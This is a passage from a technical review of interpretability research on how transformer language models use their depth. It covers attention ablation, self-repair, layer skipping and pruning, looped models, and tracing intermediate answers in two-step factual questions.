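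Removing attention layers may change a model even when its multiple-choice score stays the same. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to sixteen attention sublayers from five models, including two from the newer Qwen-3 family. Accuracy often changed little, but the models' confidence became a worse guide to whether their answers were right. Some of the stable scores were also no better than chance to begin with. On a two-answer sentiment test, Llama-2-7B scored 49.4% when intact and 49.1% with eight sublayers removed. On another sentiment test, removing a single sublayer raised its accuracy from 62.3% to 78.0%, most likely because the removal shifted the model's preference between the two labels.

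### Why ablation results are hard to interpret

Ablation can exaggerate a component's importance because it gives later layers unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a head always adds 5 to one coordinate of the residual stream, and adds 1 or −1 to another depending on the prompt. Only the second number carries information about the prompt. Setting the head's output to zero removes both numbers, and later layers that rely on the constant 5 may fail. Replacing the output with its average across prompts keeps the 5 and removes only the information.

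*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes mean replacement as less likely to create unusual states, though it only partly solves the problem. In this example, the average of 1 and −1 is 0, which the head never produces. Patching in the head's output from another prompt gives a realistic value, but that value may carry misleading information.

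The choice of ablation method can reverse a conclusion. Mamidanna and colleagues tested whether tokens need to exchange information in the early layers. With their averaging method, Llama-3-8B could do without this exchange for the first fifteen layers. Simpler methods, such as copying each token's initial vector past those layers, ruined performance, and anyone using only those methods would have concluded that early exchange was essential. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz and the attention-pruning studies delete late attention outright, so the damage they report may overstate how much models depend on the information it carries.

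The cumulative damage is also hard to attribute to any one layer. Llama-3-8B lost only 1.8 points from its first twelve removals but another 10.4 from the next four. Those four sublayers may be especially important, or they may have been compensating for the twelve already removed. As Kadem and Zheng point out, if two components do the same job, removing either one does little harm but removing both does a lot. Recalculating the importance scores after each removal did not help in Mistral-7B. With eight sublayers removed, the four-test average was 62.1, compared with 66.9 when He and colleagues calculated the scores only once.

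Ablation can also understate a layer's importance, because later parts of the network may compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when one attention sublayer was removed, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have explained the compensation.

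Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual heads. They compared how much a head's own output raises the correct token's score (its direct effect) with how far that score falls when the head is removed. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. It was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

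Part of the repair requires no backup component at all. Before the output layer, the network divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that reflects its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the correct token's score as

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

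As a hypothetical example, suppose the original score is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head takes away 0.51, but the rescaling adds 0.30, so the score falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

Other repair comes from specific heads. In the John-and-Mary task, three heads of GPT-2 small copy the name to the output. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), when these three are removed, two later heads that normally suppress the copied name account for 39% of the repair.

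Self-repair may help explain why removing a few late attention sublayers often has so little effect. Skipping all attention from layer $k$ upward is a harsher test partly because it also removes any later attention that could have compensated.

### A single-step control, worked through

A single-step control would show whether later attention matters for composition in particular. The test of $g$ alone should use the same intermediate answers that occur in the two-step questions, and all the tests should use the direct format. It also helps to repeat everything with the same number of *early* attention sublayers removed. The figures in this example are invented:

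| Accuracy | Intact | Late attention removed | Early attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ alone | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| $g$ alone | 96% | 80% | 58% |
| $g(f(x))$, measured | 90% | 45% | 33% |
| $g(f(x))$, expected from the parts | – | 69% | 33% |
| loss that the parts don't explain | – | 24 points | 0 points |

If errors in the two steps are independent, the intact model should answer 0.98 × 0.96 = 94% of the two-step questions. It answers 90%, or 0.957 times as many, so it was already slightly worse at composing than its single steps would suggest. The expected accuracy after a removal includes the same factor:

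- late attention removed: 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.957 = 69%
- early attention removed: 0.60 × 0.58 × 0.957 = 33%

Removing early attention lowers scores on the two-step questions by 57 points, but worse performance on the single steps accounts for the entire drop. Removing late attention lowers them by 45 points. Worse performance on the single steps accounts for 21 of those points, and the other 24 are specific to composition. Comparing only the two-step scores would therefore make early attention look more important for composition than late attention, which is wrong.

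The errors may not be independent, since a model that has learned little about an obscure person may fail at both steps. The experimenter can avoid assuming independence by counting the questions on which the model gets both single steps right but the combination wrong. The intact model does this on at most 10% of questions, because it fails only 10% of the combinations. With late attention removed, the model must get both steps right on at least 70% of questions (90% + 80% − 100%), but it answers only 45% of the combinations correctly. It therefore gets both steps right but the combination wrong on at least 25% of questions.

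A result like this would show that composing depends on later attention more than the single steps do, but not that later attention applies either function. In the small network that Zhang and colleagues trained, for instance, late attention fetched the intermediate answer for the second lookup. The test also requires that the intact model composes rather than recalling memorised answers to the two-step questions, because otherwise there is no composition for the removal to damage.

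Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's arithmetic result can't be used for this test because accuracy on the single steps was already at chance. The restricted version of Llama-3-8B still solved 85.4% of the two-number sums that the intact model had solved. If adding three numbers means doing two such additions in a row, it should have solved roughly 73% of the three-number sums that the intact model had solved (0.854 × 0.854), but it solved 99.5% of them. Blocking the last position from reading the numbers after layer 17 therefore did not measurably harm composition. The comparison is biased in favor of the three-number sums because Mamidanna and colleagues chose which layers to restrict by testing on those sums. The model might also add all three numbers at once, in which case there is no intermediate sum for late attention to retrieve.

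## Skipping whole layers and measuring whether later ones build on earlier ones

Switching off attention leaves the MLPs running, and a test score shows only whether the model still answers correctly. Csordás and colleagues instead skipped whole layers and measured how this changed the remaining layers' outputs. If the later half of a model chains several steps together, skipping one of its layers should disturb the layers above it. They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random GSM8K problems, and repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models.

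### How much each layer adds

Their first measurement needs no intervention. It compares the size of what each sublayer writes with the size of the residual stream it writes to:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert} \text{ for attention}, \qquad \frac{\lVert m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l + a_l \rVert} \text{ for the MLP}.$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, these ratios hold up through the first half of the network, fall sharply near the middle, most steeply for attention, and rise again only in the last few layers. This seems to count against the 2023 claim, although a small addition can still carry a decisive piece of information. The architecture should also cause some decline. The stream grows as sublayers add to it, while Norm keeps their inputs at a standard size, and most training penalises the large weights that later sublayers would need to match that growth.

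The direction of the layers' additions changes at about the same depth. Most layers before the midpoint partly erase what is in the residual stream, while later layers mostly strengthen it. After the midpoint, the unembedding readout also starts to converge on the model's final prediction.

### Skipping a layer

For the main experiment, Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally and recorded the stream $h_l$ at every layer. They then ran it again without layer $s$, by setting $\bar h_{s+1} = \bar h_s$, and recorded the new stream $\bar h_l$. The effect on a later layer $l$ is

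$$E(s,l) = \frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l \rVert}.$$

The measure is 0 if layer $l$ writes the same thing as before, and 1 if the change is as large as the layer's original contribution. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts, because a layer might matter only for a few tokens.

In the imaginary twelve-layer network from the beginning, skipping layer 3 would make layer 6 read a 2 instead of a 5. Layer 6 would then write 9 instead of 8, so $E(3,6)$ would be large. Skipping layer 11 would make the output wrong without changing what any other layer writes.

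Skipping a single layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B usually had little effect on what later layers added to the residual stream, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers make important but largely independent adjustments to the prediction.

In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only at later positions, so any effect had to travel through attention from one token to another. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the top. The late layers therefore matter for the token the model is about to produce, but they compute almost nothing that later tokens use.

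Late attention can still be essential for composing, as it is in the eight-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained. There, the intermediate answer forms by layer 5 at an earlier position, and attention in layers 6 to 8 retrieves it. Skipping layers 6 to 8 at the earlier position would do no harm, because the answer is already there, so the network would look like one whose later half does nothing for future tokens.

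*Residual erasure* tests this possibility more directly. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector after a given layer with an average vector, left the other tokens alone and recorded how much the predicted answer changed. This shows how deep into the network that token's information still affects the answer. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, erasing any of the tokens affected the answer until about the middle of the network and had very little effect afterwards. Numbers used in the later steps did not stay relevant any deeper into the network than those used in the first. This agrees with the finding by Mamidanna and colleagues that Llama-3-8B can add three numbers when the last position reads them only in layers 16 and 17. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but erasure in the second half of the network again had little effect.

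Qwen 3 32B does not fit this pattern. Its early layers seem to work independently of one another, and little information moves between tokens until around layer 40 of 64, when a single layer moves most of it. A claim about attention in the later half of the layers would describe this model much better than it describes Llama.

### Do harder problems use deeper layers?

If models solve a problem in successive steps, problems with more steps might need later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues defined a *depth score*,

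$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens, averaged over the layers above it. The score is the average depth of the layers that matter, weighted by how much they matter. They calculated it for MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain facts together, by the number of facts in the chain, and for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, by difficulty level. Each group had 20 examples. The score did not rise with the number of steps or with difficulty.

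They infer that the models do not break a problem into parts, solve the parts and combine the results. This inference goes further than the evidence, for several reasons.

The score counts only effects on later tokens. If a model performs the second step at the position where it produces the answer, the score would miss that step, because the next position receives the answer as text and doesn't need to get it from the residual stream. The version of the skipping test that includes the current token would detect the step, but Csordás and colleagues ran that version on GSM8K, where solutions are written out step by step and a single forward pass may only have to do one step.

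A weighted average is also insensitive to small circuits. Suppose the first 40 layers matter equally and the rest don't matter at all. The score is then 20.5. If a harder question also used layers 45 and 46 just as heavily, the score would rise only to 21.7, which is easy to miss with 20 examples per group. The measurement is better at ruling out large shifts. If an extra step took ten more layers, increasing the number of equally important layers from 30 to 40, the score would rise from 15.5 to 20.5.

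Any shift may be small, because going from two lookups to four takes only one more layer under the k-hop formula. A model could also use the same range of layers for every problem, but more fully when there are more steps.

Pooling examples can also give misleading results. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, individual examples showed that the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer, but the pooled measurements suggested that the model had begun to use much more of its depth.

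Finally, the later layers would be just as inactive if the model did all its composition in the first half as if it did none. The Llama results are therefore better evidence against *late* composition than against composition in general. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained how the models solve harder problems without using more depth.

### Other measurements of effective depth

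Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models didn't consistently use more depth as tasks got harder, from everyday text completion (HellaSwag) to school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME24). Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more depth per token either, which suggests that they improve by writing more steps.

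"Effective depth" depends heavily on how one measures it, however. Hu and colleagues used three definitions: the layer where additions switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it, the layer where the readout's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the readout's top five tokens first overlap the final five by more than 30%. On GSM8K, these gave:

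| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Half the distance | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 46 | 57 | 59 |

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are unstable. A value of 1 in a 28-layer model can't mean that the remaining layers do nothing, so a result that depends on a single threshold is weak evidence.

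*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) challenges earlier studies most directly, arguing that they defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. It tested models on short family stories that they had to complete with one word. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. Each story linked two to ten relations in a chain, with 100 stories for each length. In most of the smaller pretrained models, the readout began to improve at the same layer for all lengths. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to improve several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

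Patching showed that in longer stories, information about a relation generally left its own token earlier, and in one set of stories it also began to reach the final position earlier. The pretrained models therefore seem to have used more depth for longer chains by starting sooner, which does not support a special role for the later half of the layers. Longer chains also came with longer texts, so the models may have needed the extra layers to read more sentences rather than to combine more relations. Testing the models on long stories in which only two relations matter would separate these explanations.

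Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, correct answers to longer chains appeared later in the network. When they updated only the attention matrices, the answers appeared at similar depths for every length. Yet only the attention-tuned models kept their accuracy on chains of 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than any in training. Using more layers for longer chains may be a handicap here, because a network that already needs all its layers for ten relations has no more to use for fifteen.

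### What refining a prediction can include

Csordás and colleagues describe the later layers as refining the output distribution. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that this refinement can include selecting the answer. They applied the learned readout of Belrose and colleagues to four models, including Llama3-8B. In multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top of the predictions in the first half of the network, and the later layers determined which one ranked first.

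They checked this in Pythia-6.9B by taking internal states from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserting them into a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the states were inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they were inserted at a late one. The internal states therefore determine the set of answer options only in the later layers.

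The layer at which a word became the top prediction also varied, typically from around layer 5 for words like "the" to closer to layer 20 for nouns and verbs. This is evidence against a strictly fixed use of depth, but the variation relates to how predictable a word is rather than how many steps the model must combine.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest that many layers look interchangeable because they estimate the same thing and the model averages their estimates. If the errors of $\ell$ layers are independent, averaging makes the squared error proportional to $1/\ell$. Using about 200 data points from models of different sizes, they estimated that the part of the prediction error that depends on depth falls as $\ell^{-1.2 \pm 0.3}$. This fits averaging, although other mechanisms could produce the same curve. *Emergent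 Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) traces the averaging to the nonlinearity of attention.

Averaging does not rule out composition. Liu and colleagues point out that layers could form groups with different functions and average only within each group. One group might then perform the first step and a later group the second. Their fit also covers ordinary text, where few tokens are likely to need chained lookups.

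The groups might keep their relative positions as networks get deeper. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. This gives some support for describing a pretrained model in terms of halves rather than steps, but it comes from a single pair of models.

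### Pruning whole layers

Deleting layers for good tests whether a model needs them, without asking what they pass to one another. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of $n$ consecutive layers that changed the stream's direction least, using the distance

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(h_l, h_{l+n})\big)$$

at the last token. The best block was usually deep in the network but excluded the final layer. They removed it and then "healed" the model with a little further training on web text.

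On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy until 45% to 55% of their layers were removed. The limit was about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Beyond these limits, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. But Llama-2-70B's scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper ones are useful for reasoning.

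They also considered whether pruning mainly harms tasks in which the model has to write a lot before answering. They favour the first explanation because MMLU scores held up about as well under pruning with written reasoning as without it. But even the intact model scored only about 43% with written reasoning, against 69% without it, so the reasoning was evidently not helping. The HellaSwag results are also a problem for their explanation. The task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short text, which doesn't obviously require a chain of steps, yet scores on it also fell immediately.

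The GSM8K result is compatible with what Csordás and colleagues found, because damage to each token can spoil a written solution even if the late layers never connect one step to another. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) likewise reports that removing two or three layers eliminated the gains models normally make from longer written reasoning.

Removing a layer from the first half can also do serious damage. When Song and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3-8B, GSM8K accuracy dropped sharply for layers 6, 23 and 35, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. Layer 35 is the last layer, but layer 6 is well inside the first half. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* also found that the critical layers differ between model families, and that some deep Llama layers could be removed with little damage. All these experiments remove the MLP along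 with the attention, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

### Training can change how a model uses its depth

Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on DeepMind Math, a set of generated mathematics problems, and applied residual erasure to four examples. These models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, so not all transformers show the pattern found in Llama. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, an architecture that reuses the same weights at successive depths, much like the shared-weight networks described earlier.

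The training objective also mattered. A standard transformer trained to predict both the questions and the answers left much of its second half unused, as the language models did, but it used significantly more layers when trained to predict only the answers. Csordás and colleagues suggest that modelling the questions, which are largely unpredictable, takes up capacity. On a test with longer calculations, training the models to predict only the answers raised accuracy from 41% to 48% for the standard transformer and from 36% to 63% for MoEUT. However, the researchers judged the use of depth by eye, and every model got one of the examples wrong.

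A different training schedule can have a similar effect without changing the final architecture. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) started with shallow networks and repeatedly duplicated middle layers during training. The resulting 24-layer models had higher depth scores than a standard model on MATH and MQuAKE. On a task of following variable assignments, such as a=3, c=a, c=?, the standard model's readout reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' readouts kept improving until the last layer.

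The same group then compared grown models with *looped* ones, which run a block of layers several times in each forward pass. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found higher depth scores in both kinds than in the standard model, but their accuracy differed greatly:

| Model, all 24 layers deep when run | Distinct layers | Word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
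| standard | 24 | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| grown | 24 | 18.2% | 48.0% |
| four layers, run six times | 4 | 3.4% | 33.8% |
| middle four layers run four times | 12 | 6.9% | 39.9% |

The looped models are probably weak on word problems because they have fewer distinct weights. A high depth score means that later layers affect later tokens, but this is evidently not enough to make a model good at multi-step problems.

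Repeating layers doesn't guarantee that each repetition performs one step either. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) found in *Beyond the Training Horizon* that looped transformers can solve longer chains than they were trained on without representing every intermediate state. In the two-step task in *DiscoLoop* (2026), however, the second loop did perform the composition, though imperfectly outside the training distribution.

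The best evidence that later attention can matter specifically for composition also comes from looped models. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) studied two pretrained Ouro models, which run their whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times. Each prompt lists who has which box and which colour each box contains, and ends with a question such as "What color is in Bob's box?" Between the first loop and the third, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% in the smaller model and from 65% to 99.5% in the larger one. On single-step control questions, which need only one of the two facts, the models already scored above 95% after the first loop, so the later loops helped mainly with combining the facts.

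To find out what the later loops contribute, Mu and Wang saved the attention queries from the third loop at the last position and inserted them into the first loop. Queries are matched against keys to determine which positions attention reads from. This change corrected 90% and 97% of the questions that the models had answered wrongly after one loop and correctly after three. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about the same as guessing among four colours. Inserting the late keys and values for the two relevant facts instead corrected 26% and 33%, so the first loop's errors came mostly from its queries.

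In another test, they took the queries from a prompt in which Bob had a different box. The most common response, in 45% and 48% of cases, was the colour that the *current* prompt gave for that other box. This suggests that the queries often direct attention to a box rather than contain the answer, although the larger model also relied partly on the position of the facts in the prompt.

Each loop runs the entire stack, so "later" here means after an earlier pass through all the layers. The attention that finds the colour uses the same weights as the attention in the first loop. This supports a role for attention after the first lookup, but not a special role for the weights in the back half of the stack. The effect was weaker on natural questions, where the inserted queries helped only the larger model. In two non-looped models, inserting queries from deeper layers into shallower ones barely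 helped, but the layers were at most 16 apart, compared with 48 in the smaller Ouro model.

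## Tracing the intermediate answer in two-step questions

Measurements on whole layers can show how much of a model's depth is used, but not what those layers compute. Two-step factual questions make the computation easier to study because the intermediate answer is a specific word. Suppose a model correctly names Baghdad as the capital of the country that contains Taq-i Kisra, an ancient palace. Researchers can search the model's internal states for a representation of "Iraq", replace it with that of another country and see whether the answer changes.

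### Failing to combine facts the model knows

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested language models on 18 two-step tasks in the direct format. Nine tasks chain facts about books, songs, films, places, people or products. Three translate the opposite of a word into another language, and four do arithmetic, such as adding 10 and then doubling. Of the last two, one drops a word's final letter and reverses the rest, and the other rotates a colour's hue and names the result.

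Each prompt gives ten solved examples and a new input, without describing the task. For instance, a prompt pairs ten films with their directors' birth years and ends with "Cape Fear". The correct answer is 1942, the year the film's director, Martin Scorsese, was born.

The *compositionality gap* is the share of multi-step questions that a model answers incorrectly, among those for which it answers every individual step correctly. Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, when they found the gap in GPT-3 models. The measure controls for single-step knowledge on each question, so it excludes failures that come from not knowing one of the facts.

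On four representative tasks with 100 examples each, the gap fell from 72% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% for the 405-billion-parameter one. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Across all 18 tasks, the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 20% to 100%.

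Models that write out their reasoning had smaller gaps. With up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

Some of the failures in the direct format may occur because the model infers the wrong task from the ten examples, not because it fails to compose. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap narrowed faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model came much closer to closing it. The 39% is therefore specific to prompts that give only examples.

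### Two routes to a correct answer

To see how models succeed, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the unembedding readout after each layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at every token of the new input. They scored each candidate word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word is the top prediction, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. They used only questions on which the model got both the individual steps and the combined question right, and dropped six tasks that had fewer than ten such questions.

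When the model turned "bogus" into the Spanish *auténtico*, the English word "authentic" typically became readable partway through the network, before the Spanish answer. In the film task, however, the director's name never became readable before the year appeared.

Individual questions also mostly split into two groups. In 82% of them, the intermediate answer's highest score at any layer was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The pattern could differ even between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 and doubling versus adding 100 and doubling.

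The strength of the readable intermediate answer was only weakly related to whether the model was right. It accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks ($r^2 = 0.22$). When all tasks were pooled, intermediate answers looked weaker in questions the model got wrong, but many of them were clearly readable in the results for single tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute the pooled difference to the mix of tasks.

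They found a better predictor in the codes that the model uses for words. Write $e(x)$ for the input code of $x$ and $u(y)$ for the code by which the unembedding recognises the answer $y$. For each task, they looked for one fixed vector $t$ such that

$$u\big(g(f(x))\big) \approx e(x) + t.$$

They fitted $t$ on 100 examples and measured how closely the two sides aligned in direction on the rest. Tasks with a better fit showed weaker traces of an intermediate answer ($r^2 = 0.65$). In four other models, $r^2$ was between 0.61 and 0.75. They suggest that if one fixed shift takes the model from input to answer, the model does not have to compute $f(x)$ along the way.

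That is plausible, but the correlation is based on only about a dozen tasks and fell to 0.30 with a different readout. The fit may also look better than it should on tasks whose answers are numbers. If the codes for different years are similar, a single vector that points towards years in general will be close to every answer without distinguishing one film from another.

A blank readout doesn't prove that the model skipped the first step either, and this one followed only the first token of each name.

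### Testing whether the model uses the intermediate answer

In an appendix, Khandelwal and Pavlick patched states between tasks that share the first function but differ in the second. Suppose the model gives the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus" in one run and the German for the opposite of "hot", *kalt*, in another. The experimenter saves a state from the German run, at the point where the intermediate answer "cold" is most readable, and inserts it into the Spanish run. If the state represents "cold" and the remaining layers translate it, the model should move towards the Spanish *frío*, which neither run would otherwise produce.

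They inserted the states at layer 18 of 28, where intermediate answers were typically most readable. The average effects on the antonym tasks, with this example filled in, were:

| Possible answer | Example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| correct answer of the Spanish run | *auténtico* | −0.95 |
| same word, other language | German for "authentic" | −0.40 |
| inserted word, Spanish | *frío* | +0.20 |
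| inserted word, German | *kalt* | +0.24 |

The rise for *frío* shows that the inserted state contained the intermediate answer and that layers after 18 applied the second function to it. But *kalt* rose slightly more, so the state also carried either the finished German answer or the instruction to translate into German. The effects were smaller for questions about companies, and smaller still for those where the readout had found no intermediate answer.

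In the antonym tasks, then, at least part of the second step happens in the later half of the network. But this may be because models generally determine the output language late, even when translation is the only step. Running the same readouts on plain English-to-Spanish translation would test this. The patch also replaced the whole residual stream at one position, so it does not show whether attention or an MLP did the translation.

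### When each step happens

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied timing in six models, using questions that name both steps. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers started with 82,020 questions based on Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since the model might be guessing or relying on a direct association.

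They replaced the plain readout with *Patchscopes*, which turns an internal state into a sentence. They saved a state from the original question and inserted it into a second prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model continued with a description of John Lennon, they counted the state as containing Lennon. The method often found Lennon in early layers where the plain readout did not, which is another reason for caution about the blank readouts in the film task.

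Biran and colleagues looked for the intermediate answer at the last token of "Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token of the question. They also looked for signs of information passing between the two positions. The table gives the average first layer for each event in correctly answered questions:

| Model | Layers | Lennon readable at "Imagine" | Information reaches last token | Ono readable at last token | An MLP's output favours the predicted word |
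|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 16.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 13.5 | 22.4 |

The first step comes before the second in every model. On average, the final answer became readable before the midpoint of the network in five of the six models and almost exactly at it in the sixth, although Biran and colleagues place the second step in the "mid-upper" layers. Their result is much stronger evidence that the second step follows the first than that it happens in the later half of the network.

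Even these averages may be too early, because the model processes the inserted state further while running the second prompt and could finish a lookup that the original run had only begun. If the state contained "Lennon" and "spouse" but not yet "Ono", Patchscopes might still produce her name.

Information usually reached the last token before the midpoint as well. The evidence comes from Patchscopes, readouts of what each sublayer adds, and a test that blocked attention from the last token to "Imagine" in seven consecutive layers. At least one of these gave a positive result in 78% to 97% of the correct cases. The table records only the first sign of a transfer, so it doesn't show whether attention in later layers keeps bringing in useful information.

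The later half of the layers did promote the answer to the top prediction. Biran and colleagues checked whether each sublayer's own output, passed through the unembedding, ranked the predicted word first. For correct answers, MLPs did this more often than attention in all six models. In Llama 2 13B, at least one MLP did so in 68.5% of cases, compared with 28.8% for attention. This agrees with the original readouts by Ramesh and colleagues, which jumped after late MLPs, but the MLPs may be converting an answer into readable form rather than looking it up.

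### Sending a late state back to an earlier layer

The order of the steps may explain why models fail two-step questions even when they can recall each fact separately. If the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact required for the second step, as in the small networks that failed on isolated facts.

Biran and colleagues tested this idea with *back-patching*. For questions where a model knew both facts but failed to combine them, they saved one token's residual stream after a late layer. They then reran the question and inserted the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer. The partial result then passes through some layers a second time, including those that may store the missing fact.

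For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and token, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. At the last token, where the second step takes place, the rates were:

| Model | Failures that some back-patch corrects |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 62% |

These rates depend on choosing the layers separately for each question, with knowledge of the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. If an arbitrary change had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, and the attempts were independent, trying all 500 pairs would succeed on 39% of questions. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why the rates should be compared with the success rate of equally many arbitrary changes.

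The pattern of successes is harder to attribute to luck, because back-patching at the last token in Llama 2 13B worked best from upper layers into lower ones. We would expect this if the second step needed more processing or facts from the lower layers.

The evidence that failures *begin* with a late first step is weaker. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer became readable on average at layer 11.9 in questions the model got wrong and at layer 8.9 in questions it got right. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it became readable slightly earlier in the questions the model got wrong.

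Later studies found other reasons why models fail. *CaKE* (2025) repeated back-patching on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and separated questions by whether the model could use the intermediate answer in any other two-step question. If it could, back-patching helped most. The study attributes this to a weak signal at the last token, which a second pass strengthens. If the model could never use the intermediate answer, copying the state from the first position to the last usually worked better. In those cases, the model had formed the intermediate answer but had not moved it to where the second step needed it.

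The second step can fail even when extra passes make the intermediate answer available in time. In *DiscoLoop*, the looped network still composed imperfectly outside its training distribution, although the intermediate answer was ready before the second loop and that loop contained the fact needed for the second step.

### When late attention retrieves the wrong answer

Word order also affects when the intermediate answer appears. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) uses prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold. At the word "mother", the model has not yet reached "spouse", so its state there is the same as in the single-step question about Mozart's mother. In the upper layers, that state favours the intermediate answer, "Maria".

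Llama-2-7B correctly answered 52.3% of 568 questions in which all three entities were people. In 42.4% of cases, it gave the intermediate answer, such as Maria in the Mozart question. In the other 5.3%, it answered as if the question were about the first person directly, for example, by naming Mozart's own spouse.

Yu and colleagues then estimated how much each layer and position contributed to the prediction. When the model wrongly answered "Maria", it drew more heavily on the upper-layer state at "mother" than when it answered correctly. Attention retrieved this information around layer 28, leaving only layers 28 to 31 to look up Maria's spouse. These layers raised the score for Leopold, but the retrieved state raised the score for Maria even more.

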